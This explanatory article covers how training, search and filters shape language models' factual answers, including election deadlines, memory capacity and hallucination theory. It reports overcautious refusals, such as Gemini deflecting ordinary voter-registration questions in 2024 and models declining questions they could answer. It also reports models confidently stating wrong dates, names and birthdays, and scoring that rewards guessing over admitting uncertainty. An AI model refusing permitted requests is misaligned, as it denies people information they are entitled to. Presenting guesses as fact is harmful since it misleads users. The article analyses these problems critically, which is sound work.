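# Language Models as Aids to Research and Fact-Finding, and How Post-Training Shapes Their Answers

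## What happens when someone asks a language model a factual question?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until it produces a marker that ends the answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and usually connected to a search engine. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information.

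Several stages shape a language model's answer. Some happen months earlier, during training, and others in the seconds after the user presses Enter. One ordinary question can illustrate them all: what is the last day to register to vote in Virginia for the election of November 3, 2026?

The deadline to register to vote in Virginia's 2026 general election is Friday, October 23. The Virginia Department of Elections' *Upcoming Elections* lists that date and adds that people can still register in person after it, through Election Day, and vote with a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. The question is harder for a language model than it looks because the rule changed recently. Virginia used to close its registration records for the 21 days before a general election. The legislature cut that to 10 days in *An Act to amend and reenact 24.2-416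 of the Code of Virginia* (2025), approved on March 24 of that year. Under the old rule, the 2026 deadline would have been October 12.

### Pretraining

Training begins with a network of adjustable numbers, or parameters. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text from a very large collection of documents and predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable, and moves on to the next stretch.

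A language model learns facts without anyone labeling them, because they help it predict text. For example, in a sentence that begins "Virginians must register by October", grammar alone narrows the next token to a number. To do better than guess among 31 days, the model must encode something about Virginia's election law in its parameters. According to *PretrainRL* (2026), making such predictions over an enormous amount of text compels a model to absorb factual knowledge along with grammar and meaning.

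The trained network rates some continuations as likelier than others, but it does not store facts as records with dates and sources. If the training text holds many years of pages about the 21-day rule and a few months of pages about the 10-day one, the old deadline may be the likelier continuation. *PretrainRL* treats this kind of imbalance as a primary source of hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. However, *LMEnt* (2025) found that how often a fact appeared did not by itself explain whether a model kept it. The study tested a model of one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, after every 20,000 steps of training, and the model learned and forgot facts throughout.

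So the Virginia deadline can already go wrong here, in more than one way:

- It can be missing. The November 2026 deadline appears on many pages, but the one for the March 2027 special election to the Purcellville town council (February 26) appears on very few.
- It can be outdated. Pretraining text stops at a cutoff date, and a model whose text ends before March 2025 has only the old rule.
- It can belong to somewhere else. *Voter registration deadlines*, a federal government page, explains that every state sets its own, except North Dakota, which has no registration at all. Next door to Virginia, the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Voter Registration Deadline* puts the 2026 date at October 9.

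A model can also have encoded a fact, meaning that it reproduces the fact when given text like the original, and still fail to recall it when asked an ordinary question. Systems that combine a model with web search can show a similar gap. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 2,400 questions about elections in ten states to models from six developers. Utah's mail ballots have a field for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits in 9 and the signature check in only 4. Because the models could search the web, this is not a clean test of memory,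 but they had access to the information and gave it mainly when the user already knew to ask for it.

### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably answer questions. Asked about Virginia's deadline, it might produce five more questions, as if it were continuing a list of frequently asked questions. Post-training is everything developers do next to turn the model into an assistant. It usually has four stages, though developers vary their order and sometimes mix them.

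The first is example answers. People or other models write questions with good replies, and the model trains on these by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining. It learns the form of an answer from them, such as giving the date first and the exception after it. These examples are few compared with the pretraining text, and most of the facts the model draws on come from pretraining.

The next stage is preference training. Raters, or models standing in for them, compare answers, and the training makes the favored kind more likely. Because the reward tracks approval, it can favor a wrong answer. A rater who doesn't look up the date may prefer an incorrect "October 12" to a correct but hedged "October 23, but check with your registrar". Developers use related methods to instill general habits. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), for example, describes "character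 training", which rewards Claude for responses that reflect a chosen set of values, including giving different political viewpoints equal depth and rigor.

The third part is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at, for example, a math problem, a program checks each one, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, examined what this can add by rewarding models for producing one particular line from a film. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. Raising or lowering the starting probability within the same model changed the outcome accordingly, so size alone did not explain the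 difference. With partial credit for near misses, even a behavior of almost zero probability became learnable. All-or-nothing checking therefore mostly strengthens answers that the model could already give, and is a poor way to teach a new deadline to a model that has seen only the old one.

This kind of training also narrows the range of answers. According to *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026), the updates tend to concentrate probability on outputs that the model already favors. A user who asked a model without this training the same question ten times might get October 12 six times and October 23 four times, and would see that the answer was uncertain. After the training, the user might get the same date every time, whether or not it was correct.

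Refusal training comes last. It teaches the model to decline certain requests, and the difficulty is getting it to decline only those. A question about a voter registration deadline is legitimate, for example, but a broad enough rule against election requests would block it too. Anthropic's election test pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of them in April 2026.

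### Between the question and the answer

The operator usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question. In 2024 Anthropic added Claude's cutoff date to Claude's system prompt. A model with no indication of how old its information is may give answers about the wrong election. De la Fuente and colleagues counted 36 responses in which DeepSeek V4 Pro treated 2025 as the current election cycle. They reached five of the six models through programming interfaces (APIs), where the system prompts and election safeguards of the public apps may be absent, so voters using the apps may have seen different answers.

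Many models then write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. This helps with Virginia's registration deadline, because the Code of Virginia's *Closing registration records before elections* contains no calendar date. The records close on Election Day and during the 10 days before it. For a November 3 election, those 10 days run from October 24 to November 2, so October 23 is the last open day. A model that only subtracts 10 days from November 3 gets October 24, which is a day too late. Careful counting prevents that mistake, but a model that starts from the old 21-day rule will still get the wrong date, October 12.

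Web search is the main remedy for outdated training data. The model sends a query, receives pages and composes its answer from them. In Anthropic's tests with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Sonnet 4.6 searched for 95% of them and Opus 4.7 for 92%. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, only a third of the answers without any citation were complete, probably because the model had not searched.

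A search can also return outdated information. Rutgers' *Virginia*, a university guide for student voters, lists October 13, 2025 as that year's deadline, "22 days before the election", although the page is marked as updated on July 29, 2025, four months after the law changed. The correct date was October 24, as Rock the Vote's *How to Vote in Virginia* states. A model that applied the 22-day rule to 2026 would give the wrong date, October 12, and could accurately cite the Rutgers page for it. Models also sometimes give a correct date but link to a page that doesn't contain it.

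Information can get lost in the rewording, too. "You must register by October 23" has the right date, but a reader who sees it on October 30 will wrongly conclude that it is too late to register. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported that in 2024, four of five chatbots made this false claim outright, telling users that Nevada would block them from registering in the weeks before Election Day. The state had allowed same-day registration since 2019.

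Finally, separate software may inspect the question or the draft answer and then block it, replace it or add to it. Google restricted Gemini's answers on elections during the 2024 campaign. The news site CoinGeek found in *Got election queries for Gemini* that even a question about how to register to vote produced a stock reply pointing to Google Search. A company spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Gemini was responding as intended, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024). Even if the model had encoded the answer about registration, users didn't receive it, and they couldn't tell whether the model had been trained to refuse or a filter had intervened.

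Google has since reversed its position. By September 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) described tools that show official registration deadlines in both Search and the Gemini app. On October 20, three days before Virginia's registration deadline, OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to announce that deadlines compiled by the nonprofit Democracy Works now appear directly in ChatGPT. A user who asked that week may have received a date that came from election officials rather than from the model's parameters.

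### Scoring the answers

Published error rates for questions like this one vary widely. States United found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in either system's answers in January and February 2026. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues judged 12% of English answers outdated or inaccurate. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. These studies tested different systems on different questions, and they also scored answers differently. In the round where States United found no errors, ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about governor's races. De la Fuente and colleagues counted incomplete answers separately, and these made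 up 16% of the English total. The share of good answers was 71% if incomplete ones count as failures and about 87% if they count as successes.

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It declines to answer 20 and answers the other 80, giving one citation and a stated confidence of either 90% or 60% for each.

| What the model did | Questions | Cited page contains the claim | Cited page does not |
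|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 90% confident | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct, 60% confident | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong, 60% confident | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Declined to guess | 20 | – | – |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 24 |

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly: 45 + 15, or 60%.
- Abstention is the share on which it declined to guess because the answer was uncertain: 20%. A refusal on grounds of policy is a different thing and would need its own row.
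- The hallucination rate, as the knowledge test AA-Omniscience defines it, leaves out the correct answers. Of the 40 questions that the model did not get right, it answered 20 wrongly instead of abstaining, so the rate is 50%.
- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. At 90% confidence the model was right on 45 of 50, which is a perfect match. At 60% it was right on 15 of 30, so there it was overconfident.
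- Citation support is the share of citations whose page contains the claim attached to it: 56 of 80, or 70%. Eleven of those 56 belong to wrong answers, as the Rutgers link would.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that answered 95 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a rate of 100%, because it never abstained. If the model in the table had guessed on the 20 questions it left unanswered and got four right, its accuracy would have risen to 64% and its hallucination rate to 100%.

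### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a reference source reliable may mean that its answers are correct, that it shows how sure anyone can be of them, or that it treats rival sides fairly. The measures above cover the first two, and a system can do well on one while failing the other. A model that abstained on every question would never mislead anyone about its uncertainty, but it would be useless. More often, a model gives correct answers but doesn't show how uncertain they are. De la Fuente and colleagues repeatedly found definitive answers to questions whose true answer depends on circumstances or had recently changed. Some of these answers are right, but readers can't tell which ones from the tone.

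Even-handedness is separate from accuracy. In April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, which checks whether the model engages as fully and thoughtfully with prompts from one side of politics as with those from the other. Two months later, de la Fuente and colleagues rated 64% of the same model's English answers on voting procedure as accurate and complete. These results don't conflict, because a model that gave Republicans and Democrats the same wrong registration deadline would be treating them equally while misinforming both. A model could also get every date and vote count right and still favor one party by dwelling on the other's scandals.

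## Why can a model supply facts that no person could recall unaided?

A large language model can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person, mainly because it was trained on more text than anyone could read and its parameters can store much of it. Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. Storing the answer to a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit, and more possible answers take more. A birth date that could fall on any of 28 days in any of 12 months over 200 years takes about 16 bits.

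### How much people and models store

The best-known estimate of how much people remember comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. In 1986 he reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took a test. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for good guesses, and divided the amount retained by the time spent on it. The result was about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, where a vague memory is enough, so the total includes a great deal that people could recognize but not recall unaided.

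The usual estimate is that a language model can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the values were random, a model couldn't work out one from another, and the researchers could calculate how much information each biography held (about 47 bits, excluding the name). After training on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, models of different sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter.

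Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of tokens and measured how much more compactly each string could be written with the trained model's help. Their figure includes any trace of the training data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, so the two figures are compatible.

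At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 trillion bits, about 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters.

People couldn't close the gap by studying harder. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts reading speed at 28 to 45 bits per second and says comprehension suffers above that. Someone who read at 45 bits per second, 16 hours a day for 70 years, and forgot nothing would take in about 66 billion bits, a thirtieth of what the model could hold.

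Another way of measuring human memory reverses the comparison. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* puts the brain's capacity at around a quadrillion bytes, 4,000 times the model's 2 trillion bits. But that figure estimates what the brain's connections could hold, while Landauer's estimates what people retain. Merkle objects that the brain is highly redundant, so a count of its connections is a poor guide to its memory. Similarly, a model parameter that takes up 16 bits on a disk holds only about 2 bits of knowledge.

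### Why 2 trillion bits is an upper bound

Commercial training is much messier than these experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Adding seven junk tokens for every useful one cut capacity by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. Marking the useful passages, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold because the model learned which sources were rich in facts. Compressing a finished model to save memory can also lose knowledge. When compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the test models kept only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

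A model's parameters also have to hold grammar, arithmetic and its other abilities. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this structured knowledge leaves a capacity for isolated facts that is orders of magnitude smaller than the raw parameter count. If the reduction were a hundredfold, a trillion-parameter model would still hold 20 billion bits of such facts. If it were a thousandfold, the model would hold about as much as Landauer's person, although the person's total also has to cover faces, tunes and routes.

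However, in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained tiny one-layer models for up to 40,000 passes over random facts and found that capacity grew much faster than the number of parameters. They attribute earlier, lower estimates to short training and poorly tuned settings. But their parameter count leaves out the table in which the model keeps a row of numbers for every person, place or thing, and that table grew with the data. The result is a good reason to doubt that 2 bits per parameter is a general rule, but the largest set had only 49,920 facts, which is too few to support a higher figure for a model with a trillion parameters.

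Tests of real models also show that size matters for obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. A model can use a more compact procedure for solving equations, but it still has to store the year a particular bridge was built.

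Even the 1.6-trillion-parameter model could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Models often guess when the subject is that obscure. Li's scores can also understate what a model has stored, because some models decline questions they could answer. Developers train them to do this partly to keep hazardous knowledge from users.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

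A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but could not retrieve it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish these cases. They asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. They sampled eight responses for each version, with reasoning turned off so that the model could not work the answer out. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of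 the model's gradable responses were correct in at least one version.

Knowing a fact is a stricter standard. The model gets four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist, in different words, and two run in the reverse direction and ask for the band. The model knows the fact only if it gets most of its responses right on all four. The researchers ran these questions with and without reasoning, which gave them five profiles:

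| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them (the detailed results give 26 to 34%), and with reasoning they still failed on 11 to 12%. Models trained to reason could use reasoning to recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reasoning led to correct answers for at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps models find stored answers and seldom helps them work out new ones.

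Making a model bigger helps it encode facts more than it helps it recall them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But recall failures grew, peaking at 33% even with reasoning, because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

These results seem to conflict with Li's, where accuracy on rare facts still depended on model size. The questions probably explain the difference. Developers favor Wikipedia in training, and its facts are fairly prominent, while many of Li's questions concern researchers whom few web pages mention. Li's test also scores only the final answer, so some of the apparent gaps in knowledge may be failures of recall. A model that encodes nearly all of Wikipedia may therefore still lack other facts that people ask about.

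Within Wikipedia, too, obscure facts are harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Reasoning raised recall by 11 points for the popular pages and 20 points for the obscure ones.

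A model's recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model may answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A common explanation is that pretraining trains a model to predict what comes next, so a sentence that names the band before the club gives it practice only in recalling the club from the band. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could recognize the band, so they had stored some link in both directions. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's recall gap from 9 points to 2.

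The strict definition of knowing makes recall look worse than it would to most users, who ask one question in one direction. For 40 to 50% of the facts counted as unknown, the larger models failed only the reversed questions.

### How reasoning brings facts out

Naming a bassist requires no deduction, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) varied the context Gemini 2.5 Flash had when it answered and found two mechanisms by which reasoning aids recall.

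The first way reasoning helps a model recall facts is by adding computation. A model does a limited amount of work for each token, so writing several hundred tokens first lets it do more work before it answers. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a simpler set. Asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model gave the wrong year without reasoning and the right one, 2018, after a page of "Let me think." A single repetition didn't help, and on the harder set the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

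The second mechanism, which the researchers call factual priming, depends on what the model writes. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning turned off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from that reasoning, deleted the one that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. With meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. A list of related facts seems to work somewhat like the Wikipedia opening in the encoding test, by recreating the context in which the answer appeared during training.

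The model supplies these facts itself and may invent some of them. Gekhman and colleagues used the same model, with web search, to check each intermediate fact separately. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, against 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and attempts with invented facts still did worse, although the effect looks smaller there. Keeping only attempts whose checked facts were all found to be true would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. A long, detailed explanation therefore does not guarantee a correct answer, since even one invented detail makes an error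 more likely.

Models also don't make the best use of reasoning unprompted. Ma and Hewitt found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics, probably because their training had focused on problems like those in mathematics.

Post-training can improve recall even without reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct short answers, then tested them on facts not covered in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 rose from 30% to 46%. The untrained models could usually find the same answers in 256 tries, so the training had mostly made those answers more likely to come up first. Clay and colleagues saw the same pattern with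 their line from a film. On SimpleQA, where the models had started at about 4 to 5%, the training made no real difference.

### Joining scattered literatures

Some useful knowledge can be found only by combining several sources. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson called it "undiscovered public knowledge." If one group of papers reports that A affects B, and another reports that B affects C, then A may affect C, but nobody will notice if the researchers in each group don't read the other group's work.

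Swanson's example connected about 1,000 articles on dietary fish oil with about 2,000 on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers narrow sharply. Both sets of papers discussed blood thickness, platelet clumping and blood vessel reactions, yet they seemed to have developed in isolation. Swanson proposed, from reading alone, that fish oil might help Raynaud patients. In a later letter to the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science*, Swanson pointed to a small controlled trial of 32 patients, whose results suggested that the supplements improve tolerance to cold.

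A language model has an advantage here because its training text includes both literatures. But the fact that connects them may appear in only a few obscure papers, or be stated in the opposite direction from the question, and Calderon and colleagues found that models recall such facts worst. Plausible links also far outnumber true ones, so someone still has to test the link in a trial.

Models can also supply facts from sources in languages the user doesn't read. Li regularly asks new models about Hackergame, a Chinese university's hacking contest whose puzzles have idiosyncratic Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the puzzle titles. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 contest. An English speaker could have got them by asking in English, without knowing that a Chinese source existed.

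An episode in October 2025 showed that this ability can be very useful but is easy to misdescribe. GPT-5 found published solutions by other mathematicians to several problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician, that a website listed as open. OpenAI staff wrongly announced that the model had solved the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

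The correction made the achievement smaller, but still real. A specialist who kept a careful list had missed these papers, and a mathematician who trusted the list could have spent months proving a known result again. Old solutions are easy to miss when a paper states the result in different terms or proves it as a step toward another result, because a keyword search then has little to match. The false announcement shows the risk of mistaking an old proof for a new one. A correct proof looks the same whether a model devised it or found it, so anyone who wants to call a result new has to search the literature separately.

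### Compared with people who can look things up

Comparing models with people's unaided memory is unfair to people, who seldom have to rely on memory alone. Every fact in WikiProfile came from Wikipedia, so a reader with the right article open could answer nearly all the questions, including those on the 11 to 12% of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall even with reasoning. A person could also look up Virginia's registration deadline. Looking up a settled fact with an obvious source is more reliable than relying on a model's memory, and the model's main advantage is speed.

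The advantage grows when the person doesn't know what to look up. A doctor can read about a rare disease in minutes, but first has to suspect it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that tested physicians in this situation. Generalist physicians and Microsoft's system MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the rates were 80% and 47%.

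If the physicians had lacked only facts, the reference materials should have closed much of the gap. They probably also failed to think of the right disease at the right time, and a system that can match a whole set of symptoms against thousands of diseases is well placed to suggest it. But choosing questions and tests takes judgment as well as knowledge, so the study can't show how much of MAI-DxO's lead came from stored facts. The physicians were also generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Comparing MAI-DxO with doctors who had reference materials is fairer than comparing it with doctors working from memory, but a hospital would have been harder to beat.

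## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence?

Language models often guess when they lack a fact. In the best-known explanation, pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible text, and the tests developers later use to compare models give more credit for a guess than for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

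Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to give the day and month of Kalai's birthday only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. In November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different, wrong expansion of the abbreviation PGGB.

### From writing statements to judging them

Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model would hallucinate even if that text contained none. Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Deciding whether a finished statement is valid is a yes-or-no problem of a kind that statisticians have studied for decades, and the proof carries the known difficulties of that problem over to writing. It has four steps:

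1. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
2. Set up a judging test. Half of its items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, and half are random errors.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It assigns a probability to every text, so count a text as "valid" if that probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise.
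4. Compare the judge's mistakes with the errors the model makes when it writes.

The judge can go wrong in two ways, and each has a counterpart in writing. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/E and will write it correspondingly often. If it rejects a valid text, the model rates that text as unlikely. A calibrated model still produces low-rated texts about as often as they occur in reality, and because errors far outnumber valid texts, most of the low-rated texts it produces will be errors. Together these give a lower bound:

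error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the 1/E threshold and the share of real text above it.

To illustrate the bound, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The judge rejects every date because they all fall just below it. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its error rate is 1/2. δ is zero because no date lies above the threshold. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

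Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it pushes models toward better predictions. If a model put too much or too little total probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. A small δ is a much weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, where stated confidence matches accuracy. A model that spread its probability evenly over every plausible text would meet it even if it had learned nothing.

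A model could also avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. This is consistent with the bound because people seldom decline to answer in real text, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. A database of questions and answers with a calculator, programmed to decline everything else, would never hallucinate.

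The comparison with judging also helps predict which errors a model will make. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn. Counting letters also follows a simple rule, but models read tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which it may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text, even with a better design or more reasoning.

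### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the training text lacks using a statistical method devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. By Turing's method, the next bird has an estimated 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet recorded. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model never saw. A calibrated model that tries to answer will get nearly all of those wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

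The unavoidable errors concern facts that do not appear in the training data at all. The share of facts that appear once is used only to estimate how common those errors are. The same theorem describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most roughly that share, so it gets nearly everything it saw right.

The bound is also informative only with a lot of data, because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 90 percentage points with 10,000 examples, which makes the bound useless, but only about 1.5 points with 100 million.

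Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Hallucination started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, which halved hallucination in some cases. Both results agree with the formula, in which greater miscalibration lowers the bound.

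The theory fits large commercial models less well. Turing's estimate can't explain the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured, because the models had seen and stored those facts. Kalai and colleagues face a similar difficulty with invented references, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though researchers publicize their work and most titles appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model represents such facts poorly. The general bound still applies to these errors, because it depends on the probabilities a model assigns and not on the reason for them.

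A user who gets a wrong answer can't tell whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it. The difference matters to developers because reasoning can recover many facts the model has encoded, but not a date it never saw. A model that can recognize an answer it failed to produce also has some way to check its own guess.

The proof also assumes that the training text is a collection of questions and answers with the same mix of subjects that users ask about. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

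### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of guessing. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers score models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has a model grade replies on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so even there a plausible invention may score higher than an admission of uncertainty.

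The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions, illustrate the effect. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, answered 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The usual remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose that a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold t. The scoring rule that achieves this gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns, on average, p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model that is 60% sure faces these choices:

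| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0 | Either |
| 75% | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
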